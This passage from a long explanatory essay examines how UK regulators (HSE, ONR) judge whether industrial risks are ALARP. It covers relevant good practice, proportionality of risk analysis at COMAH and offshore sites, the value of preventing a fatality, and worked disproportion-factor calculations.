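A deficient argument for the same loop could be much longer. The operator might include drawings, safety data sheets and specifications for both monitors without stating which monitor prevents the explosion or naming any measure it considered and rejected. Rushton and Finch compare reports like this to the work of a bridge builder who stands with their back to the river and throws bricks over their shoulder. The inspector finds a "pile of bricks in the river" and cannot tell whether it will bear a load. More bricks would not help, because the builder has to face the river, estimate the span and the load, and show how the bricks fit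 together.

Rushton and Finch describe an operator that considered the frequency and consequences of accidents in five separate types of study, one of them a QRA. The studies had different scopes and teams, so their results were likely to conflict, and an outsider could not tell which study the company had relied on to conclude that its risks were ALARP. Rushton and Finch wanted the company to make clear which study it had used and why, but did not insist that it reconcile the results.

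### New plant, old plant and arguments from cost

Changing a drawing costs far less than changing a working plant, so regulators expect more of new installations. HSE treats current good practice as the starting point for a new design and expects designers to look for further improvements. It suggests comparing the design with the safety levels achieved by the best existing ones. For reactors built in series, ONR allows an existing plant to serve as the template for the next one, generally without reopening every earlier argument, if the overall risk is low and not too much time has passed. The operator must still allow for differences between the sites and for lessons from building and running the first plant.

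Operators of old plant must also compare it with modern good practice, including standards that did not exist when it was built. They need not always reach those standards, because fitting new equipment may require a long shutdown, and the benefit will be smaller if the plant has only a few years left. Operators who fall short should look for partial improvements or alternatives. ONR may accept an argument based on a short remaining life only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away. It also disregards whether a particular operator can afford a measure.

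Evidence is also a problem for old plants, because their designers presumably thought they had done enough but often did not write down why. Rushton and Finch note that today's operator may have to show that the original judgement was defensible and that nothing since, including changes in technology and prices, has made further measures reasonable.

ONR says that cost-benefit analysis cannot justify poor engineering, is unnecessary in most demonstrations and is never sufficient by itself. An operator should not use it to reject relevant good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably at least as safe. Suppose a code calls for an independent alarm on petrol tanks, and an operator calculates that the alarm on its own tank would cost too much for the harm it would prevent. The code already reflects a judgement about cost across many tanks, whereas the operator's calculation depends on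 uncertain inputs for one tank, and the operator would save money by omitting the alarm.

The rule is stricter than the statute, which requires only what is reasonably practicable and does not mention good practice. An operator could in principle persuade a court that the alarm was grossly disproportionate at its site, despite the code. It would do better to argue to an inspector that the code is not relevant to its tank. If the tank holds a liquid that barely gives off vapour, the code's assumptions do not apply, and the operator can show this without assigning monetary values.

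### The danger of an unwritten rulebook

One objection to this approach is that it replaces judgement with custom. A code records a compromise between what people knew and what controls cost when they agreed it, and it may stay in use after the evidence has changed, as the noise limit in *Baker* did. Rushton and Finch criticise prescriptive rules for nearly always lagging behind what has become reasonably practicable. The same criticism applies to good practice if people treat it as a rule.

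Operators have an incentive to follow established good practice. An operator that does so has to show only that the practice fits its situation, whereas one that tries something different may have to prove that the result is equally safe. The familiar method is therefore easier to defend, even where a newer one would be better. Inspectors have a similar incentive because ONR, in its enforcement guidance, tells them to take account of the authority of the standard that an operator has missed.

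There are signs that this has happened in the nuclear industry. Nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026) reports that, after a government review of nuclear regulation in 2025, the Chancellor asked regulators and companies to deal with "proceduralism" and a reluctance to challenge established ways of working. ONR has set up a policy team, partly to correct "misunderstandings" about relevant good practice, with workshops for its own inspectors as well as for industry. Neither source measures how often good practice has blocked a better option, but the workshops for inspectors suggest that the confusion is not limited to operators.

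ONR responded further in September 2026 with a policy called *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*. According to the announcement reproduced alongside *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026), ONR emphasises in the policy that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Inspectors may draw on it when judging whether an operator has met its legal duties, and may consider sources ranging from approved codes to international practice and practice in other industries. ONR presents the policy as a way to regulate efficiently without lowering standards.

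ONR's guide of October 2025 already stated that good practice has "no legal basis" and that operators may choose another approach if it reduces the risk to ALARP. Repeating this in a separate policy makes it easier for an operator to challenge an inspector who treats guidance as law. The operator must still do the extra work of proving that an alternative is as safe. The wider choice of sources could help an operator find a precedent for an unusual design, but it also gives a cautious inspector more standards to cite.

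Regulators guard against outdated practice by revising it, though not always quickly. ONR counts its Safety Assessment Principles, the criteria its inspectors use to judge nuclear safety cases, as relevant good practice. The 2025 guide cites the 2014 edition, which had one later revision. ONR's *2026 Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs)* (2026) describes a complete overhaul to bring the principles up to modern standards. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date of the final version.

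Between revisions of a code, the main protection against outdated standards is that inspectors can ask operators what more they could do. An operator with a serious hazard has to answer even if it complies with every code, so meeting an obsolete standard should not be enough. This protection depends on inspectors pressing the question. Where a hazard is modest and a code covers it completely, they may have no reason to ask, and an old compromise can remain for years without anyone reconsidering it.

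## How much analysis chemical and offshore operators must show

Inspectors press operators hardest, and expect the most analysis, where an accident could kill many people. Under this principle, which HSE calls proportionality, the depth of an operator's analysis should increase with the scale of the hazard and with how close the risk is to the unacceptable region. A remote store holding one chemical may need little more than a comparison with the relevant code, whereas a complex plant beside a town may need a full quantitative risk assessment (QRA).

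Regulation 5(1) of COMAH requires operators of chemical sites to take "all measures necessary" against major accidents, according to the COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016). Operators of the larger sites must also demonstrate in their safety reports that they have done so. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, an internal circular for inspectors, the duty applies to each possible major accident, not just to the site as a whole. A big site may have dozens of possible major accidents. Ellis (2003), in *The Ongoing Challenge of Demonstrating ALARP in COMAH Safety Reports*, recalls that most operators tried to avoid the cost of using QRA extensively on so many.

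### Rough scores first, calculations where needed

HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for highly flammable liquids explains what assessors should expect at each depth of analysis. In the simplest analysis, an operator compares a representative selection of its hazards with recognised codes, and may not need to give any probabilities. HSE considers this usually satisfactory for low-hazard sites. As the hazard grows, operators sort accidents into broad bands of likelihood and severity, and as it grows further, they calculate both. Even a quantified assessment need not include an FN-curve or a map of risk around the site.

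Mullins and Patel (2001), in *Demonstration of ALARP within COMAH Safety Reports*, describe a site where road tankers delivered solvent. A team scored five possible accidents from 1 to 4 for both consequence and likelihood, then multiplied the two scores. Only one accident, an operator connecting the tanker wrongly, rated as high risk, with a score of 3 × 4 = 12. The site's managers ordered a more detailed study of it. The other four scored 4 or 6. For three of them, the managers listed improvements to consider, such as wheel chocks, barriers and automatic shut-off. They judged the existing safeguards adequate for the fourth.

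The scores are less precise than they look. A likelihood of 2 covered anything from once in 100 years to once in 10,000 years, so two accidents with the same score could differ a hundredfold in frequency. The company's bands also overlapped, so a score of 9 counted as both medium and high. These problems matter more if the operator offers the score as proof that nothing else is needed than if the score only decides which accidents to study further.

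Ellis gives a harder case, a site near housing where road tankers delivered liquid sulphur dioxide. If a driver moved off with the hose still connected, the hose could rupture and release a toxic cloud. The team modelled the cloud and found it could kill people several hundred metres away, so they put the accident in the most severe category. They estimated its frequency from known incidents with similar technology, then divided by ten to account for the gates and the emergency shut-down system. That gave a band between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years, which put the risk in the upper part of the tolerable region.

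The team then looked at an industry code for sulphur dioxide storage and found that the site had none of the code's five suggested protections against a tanker driving away. They chose a barrier that stays locked while the hose is connected. Later, HSE began asking operators to consider every feasible measure and justify those they left out. The team searched again and, without needing a better estimate of the frequency, added a procedure for taking the driver's keys during unloading.

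The keys show why HSE distinguished the rigour of the risk assessment from the depth of the ALARP demonstration. An operator can search much harder for safeguards without calculating anything more precisely. HSE expected both to increase with the risk, as Ellis set out in a table based on an earlier version of the circular. A simplified form is:

| Where the risk lies | Risk assessment | ALARP demonstration |
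|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | QRA | None possible: the operator must reduce the risk regardless of cost |
| Upper part of the tolerable region | Semi-quantitative, or QRA close to the limit | Good practice, plus further measures under a cost test weighted heavily towards safety |
| Lower part of the tolerable region | Semi-quantitative, or qualitative close to the lower boundary | Good practice, plus further measures under a milder cost test |
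| Broadly acceptable | Qualitative | Good practice |

Ellis reports that around 35% of sites that submitted early safety reports in February 2001 had them rejected. The main reason was that operators had not linked each major accident to the measures that protected against it, rather than a shortage of numbers.

### Counting possible deaths

HSE suggested sorting sites by the greatest number of people that any one accident could kill (Nmax). Operators have to estimate casualties anyway. *COMAH Safety Reports*, an HSE circular on the consequences of accidents, lists the "extent and severity" of major accidents as part of the minimum content of a safety report, and HSE's solicitors confirmed that inspectors could enforce this. Extent is roughly how far the danger reaches. Severity depends on who is there, so accidents at two identical tanks would have the same extent but different severity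 if one tank stood in a field and the other beside a school.

Operators were reluctant to supply casualty figures because the reports go on a public register. HSE let them use bands instead, such as 5 to 20 or 20 to 100 possible deaths, but warned assessors that operators might choose the lower band when an estimate spanned two. For example, an operator might report an accident that could kill 50 to 150 people as "20 to 100".

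Inspectors could turn Nmax into a rough estimate of societal risk with a tool called ARICOMAH. It relies on a pattern in past accidents: those that kill at least ten times as many people happen about a tenth as often. If that pattern holds at a particular site, one point on the FN-curve fixes the rest. Suppose that the worst accident would kill 100 people and would happen once in a million years. Accidents killing ten or more would then happen once in 100,000 years, and accidents killing at least one person once in 10,000 years. Adding the frequencies for every number of deaths from 1 to 100 gives the average number of deaths per year:

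0.0001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 0.00052

That is about one death in 1,900 years, which matches the boundary below which HSE treated societal risk as broadly acceptable. HSE gave this boundary as 520 without a unit, but the arithmetic fits if the unit is deaths per million years. The upper boundary was 75,000, or about one death every 13 years in the same unit. HSE derived it from its published limit for accidents that kill 50 people or more, again by assuming the pattern in past accidents. It told inspectors to treat the results as indications because the inputs could be very uncertain. It also developed a better tool, QuickFN, for common substances such as chlorine.

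The rough estimate mattered even when an operator relied entirely on good practice. Under the circular, HSE would regard good practice as all measures necessary only if someone could show that the societal risk was broadly acceptable, for example with one of these tools, and if no individual faced a relatively high risk that was not ALARP. An inspector's acceptance of an operator's report might therefore depend on a calculated probability of disaster that the report did not contain.

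### Needing the answer before doing the sum

The rule is circular because an operator has to know roughly how large a risk is before deciding how carefully to estimate it. HSE recognises this difficulty in *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment*, part of the manual its assessors use. An operator can settle the right depth of analysis only after working out all the required contents of the safety report, and HSE calls this "an iterative process" for both the operator and the assessor. In practice, the operator makes a coarse assessment, then refines it for the accidents that look worst.

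Screening by consequence avoids much of the circularity. Before anyone estimates how often a pipe will fail, an operator knows how much of a substance it holds and how poisonous or flammable it is, and can count the people nearby. HSE tells assessors to consider these facts when deciding how much to expect from an operator. They are often enough to distinguish the most hazardous sites from the least hazardous without a failure rate. For example, a refinery deserves more scrutiny than a simple chemical warehouse, and HSE might expect evidence of a full risk-based inspection regime from the refinery but probably not from the warehouse. For explosives sites, HSE's *Risk analyses or 'predictive' aspects of comah safety reports* allows a small group of knowledgeable people to make a first estimate of consequences and likelihood by expert judgement.

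But the operator still has to consider likelihood when deciding which worst case to examine. Ellis's study teams often had to ask whether an accident was credible, for instance whether a vessel fitted with pressure relief could still burst. When choosing the worst credible outcome, they generally counted only passive protection, such as a bund (a wall that contains a spill). This stops an operator from ruling out a disaster because an alarm is fitted, but it still requires judgement, since "credible" means likely enough to be worth considering.

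Counting deaths can also miss a frequent danger to one person. Suppose a process could kill only the worker who tends it, but would do so once in 500 years. The process falls in the lowest casualty band, yet the worker's yearly risk of 1 in 500 is twice HSE's upper limit. Inspectors therefore also have to consider individual risk, which requires at least a rough estimate of how often the accident would happen.

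Those frequencies are the weak part of the analysis. Ellis found that teams had far more difficulty choosing a frequency band than a consequence category, because most chemical processes are complex. Ellis took this as a sign of the benefits of full quantification, but it could equally be a reason to doubt the quantified result. A second HSE circular for inspectors, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, puts the uncertainty in the frequency of an accident at a factor of ten or more. For members of the public, the tolerable region spans only a factor of 100, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. An estimate that rough can distinguish a site near the top of the region from one near the bottom, but it cannot reliably place a site in the middle.

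This is probably good enough for choosing a method. An operator that overestimates the danger pays for an unnecessary study, and an assessor can ask for more analysis if the operator underestimates it. The casualty estimates also tend to be too high, according to Ellis, because analysts make conservative assumptions. A bigger problem is that the rule requires the most calculation for the worst accidents, which generally have the least data because they are the rarest.

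### The withdrawn circulars

HSE has withdrawn both circulars, SPC/Permissioning/37 and 39. The copies on its website, last updated in January 2026, carry a withdrawal notice that gives no date or reason. They remain a useful record of how inspectors set the depth of analysis, but an operator can no longer cite them as current guidance.

Circular 37 contained the method described above and advice on proportion factors. Circular 39 set out the policy of HID, the division of HSE then responsible for major hazards, and relied more on judgement. Under this policy, risks were ALARP if neither the inspectors nor the operator could identify a further measure that looked reasonable at first sight. HSE expected to make most decisions fairly quickly, and thought that many needed only professional judgement based on estimates of a measure's cost and the casualties it would prevent, perhaps with a crude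 cost-benefit analysis. According to the circular, following a code might not be enough, because most onshore guidance did not deal adequately with risks to the public, such as people living beside a tank. The circular had a separate precautionary rule for very uncertain dangers.

The two circulars conflicted on societal risk. In circular 37, HSE's policy was not to enforce improvements justified purely by societal risk, but to ask operators to make the cheaper ones voluntarily. In circular 39, HSE said that an operator must adopt a measure if it was reasonably practicable on the basis of either individual or societal risk. An inspector could have reached opposite conclusions about a plant that exposed each of its thousands of neighbours to a very small risk, depending on which circular they followed.

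Other guidance still depends on them. The circular on casualty estimates, which HSE had not marked as withdrawn as of December 2025, refers assessors to circular 37 for details. The COMAH Competent Authority listed both circulars as relevant guidance in 2016 and repeated the rule that analysis should go deeper as a risk approaches the unacceptable boundary. It added that HSE and the environmental regulator may legitimately reach different conclusions about how much analysis the same site needs, since a river may be more exposed than the neighbours.

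Assessors now work mainly from the 2015 edition of the safety report assessment manual. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* lists the manual with its separate sets of criteria for subjects such as mechanical engineering, human factors and emergency response. The "predictive criteria" bear most directly on risk assessment. Assessors use them to test whether an operator has identified what could go wrong, how badly and how often, and whether its measures are sufficient. In the older guide to flammable liquids, for example, one criterion requires the report to identify all potential major accidents and choose a representative set for analysis. Another covers whether the report demonstrates that the operator has taken all the necessary measures.

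HSE says that the updated manual did not change what assessors look for in a safety report. It also still lists the older guides for particular substances, including the one that accepts a qualitative assessment at the lowest level of hazard. Proportionality therefore still applies after the withdrawal of the circulars, though operators have lost the fullest account of where each depth of analysis begins. The operator of the petrol tank in the earlier examples has even less guidance, because HSE told assessors to consult its specialists about petrol after the 2005 petrol vapour explosion at Buncefield.

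### Offshore operators and the requirement for numbers

The law once required offshore operators to use quantitative risk assessment (QRA). In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 implemented this and required operators to include QRA in their demonstrations.

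The regulations that replaced them in 2005 no longer specified QRA. Operators still had to show that they had evaluated the risks of major accidents and were controlling them, but they could choose the method, much as operators can under COMAH. QRA remains common offshore, where crews live close to large quantities of oil and gas and cannot easily escape a fire.

The industry had by then developed its own way of choosing a method. In 1999 UKOOA, the offshore operators' trade association, published a framework that sorts decisions by how familiar they are:

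- **Type A** decisions are routine. The risks are well understood and established practice covers them, as when an operator replaces a worn valve with another of the same type. Codes and good practice normally settle the matter.
- **Type B** decisions involve some uncertainty, a departure from standard practice or a significant trade-off between risks. Engineers add risk analysis, which may include QRA and a comparison of costs and benefits.
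- **Type C** decisions are novel, very uncertain or likely to provoke strong public concern. Analysis still helps, but the values of the company and of society carry more weight, and a revised version in 2014 recommended a precautionary approach.

HSE's rule for chemical sites asked for more calculation as the risk approached the unacceptable boundary. The offshore framework instead gives calculation its largest role in the middle cases, where good practice is incomplete but engineers still know enough to make a useful estimate. Both approaches could lead to a QRA for a large and familiar hazard, such as a gas leak on a platform of ordinary design. For a large and unfamiliar hazard, HSE's rule calls for a full calculation, while the framework treats the inputs as too uncertain for a calculation to decide the matter. The framework seems more realistic about what a calculation can achieve,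 but it leaves the operator with a less definite test to pass.

### A chemical industry guideline that asks for more

Onshore practice is moving the other way. Trade associations asked HSE in 2020 to clarify what it expected from risk assessments, and the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF), where industry and regulators meet, began work on a guideline in 2021. *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* (Neilson and Nicholls, 2021) outlines the guideline's contents. Neilson heads major hazard risk assessment at HSE, and Nicholls runs the consultancy RAS.

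Under the outline, an operator has shown that risk is ALARP only when it has passed three tests. First, it must follow the hierarchy of controls and relevant good practice, or develop measures from first principles where no good practice exists. Second, the total risk from the site must meet HSE's tolerability criteria. Third, the operator must apply a cost test to further measures and adopt those that are reasonably practicable. Good practice alone is not enough. The second test also requires numerical estimates. The operator estimates how often each accident would happen, adds up the risk to the most exposed people on and off the site, and draws an FN-curve for the whole establishment.

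The group also had to settle disputes about how to calculate risk. Some operators proposed dividing the risk to the most exposed person by the number of shifts or teams, because each worker was on site for only part of the time. If five teams share a post that carries a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, dividing by five gives 1 in 10,000. This is valid only if the original figure assumed that one person was always there and did not already allow for time off.

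Neilson and Nicholls gave the first half of 2026 as the target for publication. The guideline was still out for consultation early in 2026, and RAS, writing in Chemical Industry Journal (*New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*), expected it "later in 2026". RAS predicts that the regulator will expect operators to meet the guideline once it appears. RAS sells help with compliance, so it has a reason to emphasise this, but the prediction is plausible because HSE's own head of risk assessment is involved.

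The guideline is meant for every COMAH site, including simple stores of a single substance such as liquefied petroleum gas. The outline makes some allowance for simple sites by letting operators screen out a minor accident with a short explanation, analyse a representative set of cases instead of every one, and choose a "proportionate" technique for estimating frequencies. However, Neilson and Nicholls do not show how a simple site could stop its analysis once it had complied with a code. If the final version does not either, operators that want to follow good practice in risk assessment will have to produce numerical estimates, even at low-hazard sites where HSE's older guide accepts an argument without them.

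## The view that numbers are needed

The chemical industry's new guideline may make simple sites pay for calculations they could previously avoid. The best argument for requiring these calculations starts from the legal test. An operator who says that a cost far outweighs a risk must have some idea of the size of both. If the operator doesn't disclose that idea, the decision still depends on it, but nobody else can check it. The operator of an identical plant might assume a risk ten times larger and reach the opposite conclusion.

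A company's own accounts also don't show how much it should spend on safety. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the average cost of a workplace death to the employer at £111,200 in 2025 prices. This excludes grief and suffering, which other people bear. An employer that weighed safety measures only against its own losses would spend far too little, so someone has to put a figure on the rest of the harm.

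Numbers can also show that a precaution does more harm than good. Kletz (2004), in *Looking Beyond ALARP*, recalls a proposal for extra equipment to reduce the benzene vapour escaping into chemical plants. Critics alleged that building the equipment could be expected to kill more people than the cleaner air would save. HSE gave inspectors a similar example in a circular it has since withdrawn. Storing a chemical in drums instead of a bulk tank reduces the danger to a site's neighbours but increases it for the workers who change the drums. HSE wanted the added risk subtracted from the benefit, which is hard to do without estimating both.

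### What preventing a death is worth

Analysts use the value of preventing a fatality to compare a cost with a risk in the same units. This value is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not the price of any particular person's life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay £25 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the change would prevent one death on average, and together they would pay £2.5 million for it.

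The British figure comes from road safety. TRL, a transport research organisation, put the cost of a road death in 1994 at £784,090, made up of about £511,000 in human costs, £273,000 in lost output and £510 in medical and support costs. HSE applied the transport department's value to industrial hazards, using about £1 million in 2001 and £1.65 million in 2008. It also proposed doubling the value for deaths from cancer.

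The onshore pipeline operators' association (UKOPA) now uses about £2.5 million, which is an industry estimate and not an official value. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) raises HSE's 2001 figure in line with retail prices and treats the result as a minimum. HSE's method raises the figure with national income per head as well as with inflation, because HSE assumes that people value safety more as they grow richer.

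Some advocates of calculation reject this value. Thomas (2019) says that it has "lost credibility" and instead promotes the J-value, which uses actuarial and economic data to calculate the most it is reasonable to spend on extending people's lives. J is the proposed spending divided by that maximum, and a measure is justified if J is no more than 1. Thomas calls the method fully objective, but that is a strong claim for any formula that puts a monetary value on years of life.

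### From a price to a proportion factor

The rest of the method takes two divisions:

- Cost of preventing a fatality = yearly cost of the measure ÷ deaths it prevents per year
- Proportion factor = cost of preventing a fatality ÷ value of preventing a fatality

UKOPA illustrates them with two invented stretches of gas pipeline. The operator of the suburban stretch considers more frequent patrols or protective slabs over the pipe. The operator of the rural stretch considers slabs or replacing the pipe with thicker-walled pipe. UKOPA counts life-changing injuries along with deaths.

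| Measure | Yearly cost | Casualties prevented per year | Cost per casualty prevented | Proportion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban: extra patrols | £2,700 | 0.000264 | £10.2 million | 4.1 |
| Suburban: slabs | £3,125 | 0.000364 | £8.6 million | 3.4 |
| Rural: slabs | £9,375 | 0.000370 | £25.4 million | 10.1 |
| Rural: thicker pipe | £25,000 | 0.000401 | £62.3 million | 24.9 |

Slabs prevent almost the same harm in both places, but the rural stretch needs 300 metres of slabs and the suburban stretch needs only 100. An engineer relying on general impressions might easily miss this difference, or might assume that the suburban stretch should have slabs simply because more people live there.

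The factor cannot be used to decide a case until someone chooses the point at which disproportion becomes gross, and the courts have not chosen one. In its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's nuclear inspectors took these as their starting point, and its major-hazards division used similar rules of thumb.

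That division's withdrawn circular on ALARP policy tied the factor to the tolerability framework. HSE expected the threshold to be at least 1 close to the broadly acceptable region, and possibly at least 2, because a calculated ratio of 2 may not really differ from 1 given the uncertainty. It expected at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region. Inspectors had to use professional judgement between these points. HSE (2004) did not apply the test in the unacceptable region.

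Other bodies set the threshold differently. UKOPA recommends 10 for all its members unless they already have their own figure. Ireland's energy regulator requires at least 2, and a robust justification for anything below 10. In its companion circular for chemical sites, HSE wrote only that an upper value of 10 "has been suggested", and that it was unclear how the factor should rise with risk. So even a complete calculation relies on a threshold that someone chose by judgement.

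UKOPA accepts this for the rural slabs. It calls their factor of 10.1 borderline and tells the operator to check that every assumption errs towards safety before rejecting the slabs. If the value of preventing a fatality were £2.6 million instead of £2.5 million, the factor would fall to 9.75 and the operator would have to lay the slabs.

### HSE's explosion, line by line

A draft of HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004) gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Analysts estimate the probability of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year. The plant will run for 25 years, so the chance of an explosion in that time is about 1 in 4,000. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to remove the risk completely.

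| Harm | People | Value for each | Total if the plant explodes | Total × 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,250,000 | £25,000,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injury | 40 | £140,000 | £5,600,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injury | 200 | £11,000 | £2,200,000 | £550 |
| All | 260 | | £32,800,000 | £8,200 |

HSE's sums are correct. It thought a factor above 10 was unlikely, even for such severe consequences, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

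The example leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to money and benefits that arrive later. HSE allows a rate of no more than 1.5% a year for safety benefits and at least 3.5% for future costs. The £8,200 shrinks to about £6,800 at 1.5% but would shrink to about £5,400 at 3.5%, so the lower rate favours safety.

Many people would find £82,000 a shockingly low limit for preventing 20 deaths. Supporters of calculation can reply that this reaction ignores the 1 in 4,000 chance of the accident, and HSE's own guidance gives them some support. In its introductory guide, HSE treats spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people as plainly proportionate. With the frequency, plant life and values of the 2004 example, preventing 150 deaths is worth about £47,000. With a limit of ten times that, £470,000, spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate. The introductory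 example is obvious only to a reader who assumes a more likely explosion, and HSE does not say how likely it is.

But the answer is only as good as the frequency, which, as HSE accepted, may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the other figures stay the same, the results are:

| Chance of explosion per year | Benefit of removing the risk | Spending limit at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £82,000 | £820,000 |
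| 1 in 100,000 | £8,200 | £82,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £820 | £8,200 |

Suppose a new reactor vessel would remove the risk for £200,000. On HSE's central estimate, its proportion factor is 24, so the company does not have to buy it. If explosions are ten times more likely, the factor is 2.4 and the company must buy it. The dispute over the value of a life matters much less, because raising it from £1.25 million to £2.5 million only doubles the largest item in the sum.

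HSE told inspectors to allow for this uncertainty. If an input might be wrong by a factor of three, a result that exceeds the threshold by a smaller factor is not a compelling reason to omit a measure, unless the operator has already used the most cautious value. By the same logic, an operator whose frequency estimate might be ten times too low could confidently reject only a measure costing more than £820,000. A measure costing less than £8,200 would be required even at the lowest frequency. Whether a measure costing between those sums is required depends on which frequency is right.

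Calculation therefore adds most for these borderline measures, but only if analysts know the frequency to within a factor of perhaps two or three.

The way savings are counted can also change the answer. Suppose a measure costs £100,000, brings £8,200 of safety benefit and saves the company an expected £5,000 in damage to its plant. HSE would subtract the saving from the cost, which gives a factor of 11.6. Some companies add it to the benefit instead, which gives 7.6 and makes the measure compulsory. HSE tolerates the second method because it favours safety, but two honest analysts could still disagree about whether the measure is required.

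### Train protection and sub-sea valves

The best-known British decision of this kind was about automatic train protection, which brakes a train if its driver is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast. The public inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction collision, which killed 35 people, recommended the system. After trying it on two routes, British Rail calculated that fitting the whole network would cost more than £10 million for each death prevented, several times the value it then placed on preventing one. In 1995 the government accepted that the full system was not worth its cost.

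The railway developed a cheaper system that stops trains at selected signals, and regulations made in 1999 required operators to fit it. The calculation had shifted attention from the best available protection to the protection that would save the most lives for the money. Before the cheaper system was in place, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in October 1999, and the resulting crash killed 31 people. A low expected number of deaths is compatible with a rare disaster, so the crash did not prove the arithmetic wrong. But it made the decision much harder to defend to the public, a difficulty that the cost per life saved did not include.

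Oil companies have used similar cut-offs. *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis*, a talk by the HSE inspector Rushton (2006), describes a rule that BP published in 1994 and later revised. BP considered a measure worthwhile if it cost less than $1 million per life saved, and not worthwhile above $10 million except in extraordinary circumstances. Between those figures, it considered other issues. Rushton contrasts this with sub-sea isolation valves, which can cut off the flow in a pipeline on the sea bed and cost £80 million per life saved, more than ten times BP's upper limit.

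These cases count against expensive measures, and they seem to be typical. Rushton estimated that cost-benefit analysis supported perhaps one in ten plausible proposals from operators of chemical sites. That might mean that good practice already included most of the worthwhile measures, or that operators underestimated the risk. Rushton thought that the method brought, at most, "some limited improvement in risk", and that it might do more to help engineers explain their proposals to managers.

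### Disagreements among the analysts

People who want numerical risk estimates disagree about how to use them. In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) set out to resolve a conflict between the gross disproportion test and conventional cost-benefit analysis. An economist would approve a safety measure only if its benefits at least equalled its cost, but some regulators require measures whose costs substantially exceed their benefits. With a disproportion factor of 10, an operator might have to spend £25 million to prevent one death, even though people value preventing it at £2.5 million.

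One defence of the higher factor is that it guards against underestimating the risk. If the true frequency of an explosion might be ten times the estimate, a factor of 10 stops the company from omitting a measure that is worth its cost. On this view, the factor should shrink as the evidence improves. But HSE increases it with the size of the risk, which suggests that the factor also reflects a moral judgement that people in greater danger deserve more protection.

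*ALARP and CBA all in the same game* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2015) describes ALARP, which is qualitative and holistic, and monetary cost-benefit analysis as seemingly opposite extremes. But in practice the HSE guidance already mixes them, since an inspector who chooses a factor of 3 or 10 makes a qualitative judgement within a monetary calculation.

Trade-offs can be measured in units other than money. *A comparison of CBA and MAUT for ALARP decision-making* (French, Atherton and Bedford, 1999) compares cost-benefit analysis with multi-attribute utility theory. Under that theory, decision-makers score each option on several scales, such as deaths, cost and public alarm, and then decide how much weight to give each scale. They can include public alarm without first finding a market price for it. The method makes trade-offs as explicit as cost-benefit analysis does, but the weights come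 from whoever is making the decision, so a company and its neighbours could get different answers from the same evidence. It also needs probabilities where the consequences are uncertain.

In *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, the economists Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) found ONR an impressive regulator but concluded that nobody could sensibly put a monetary value on its safety achievement as a whole. They thought that individual decisions, however, were open to economic scrutiny. Among other changes, they suggested that ONR learn more about the costs its decisions impose and refine its guidance on gross disproportion.

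### What the advocates promise, and HSE's reply

Advocates cite consistency most often as the benefit of using numbers. If every operator uses the same value for a prevented death, a pound spent on safety should prevent roughly as much harm at one site as at another. The Treasury's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* predicts that wider use of evidence-based values would increase spending on some risks and curb it where the benefits do not justify the cost. Staff at CPUC, California's utilities regulator, hoped that a quantified version of ALARP would make operators rely less on subjective judgement and give the regulator firmer grounds for its decisions on customers' bills.

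Operators also want to know when they have done enough. An inspector can always ask what more they could do, and UKOPA points out that without a limit they could spend endless time and money pursuing zero risk. A proportion factor sets that limit. It also restrains operators, because they have to itemise their costs. HSE does not let an oil company count oil that stays in the field during a shutdown as lost production, since the company can sell it later. An operator may not inflate the cost of a measure by choosing a deluxe version, or by including a long closure when the work could wait for planned maintenance.

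The third claim is that numbers make the operator's reasoning more open. A written calculation shows which lives and costs the operator counted, and a critic can change an input and see how the result changes. HSE accepted a version of this argument after Sizewell B, when it said that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how they are controlled.

HSE agrees that cost-benefit analysis can make decisions more consistent and transparent, but treats it as an aid to judgement. Like ONR, HSE does not let a calculation be the sole basis for a decision or override established good practice. Rushton gave a reason for caution by quoting William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who compared risk assessment data to a captured spy who will say anything if tortured enough.

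This reply is strongest where a good code exists. HSE considers cost-benefit analysis most useful where good practice is missing, out of date or a poor match for a complicated plant. Rushton likewise told operators that novel situations usually need quantification. But a novel plant has no accident record from which to estimate how often accidents will happen, and the answer in HSE's explosion example depended mostly on that frequency.

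HSE's withdrawn policy circular dealt with this by shifting the burden to the operator. HSE would invoke the precautionary principle if there was good reason to believe serious harm might occur and the evidence was too uncertain to rule out a measure by comparing costs and benefits. When uncertainty was large, it expected operators to adopt measures that looked reasonable at first sight.

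## The view that prediction should be dropped

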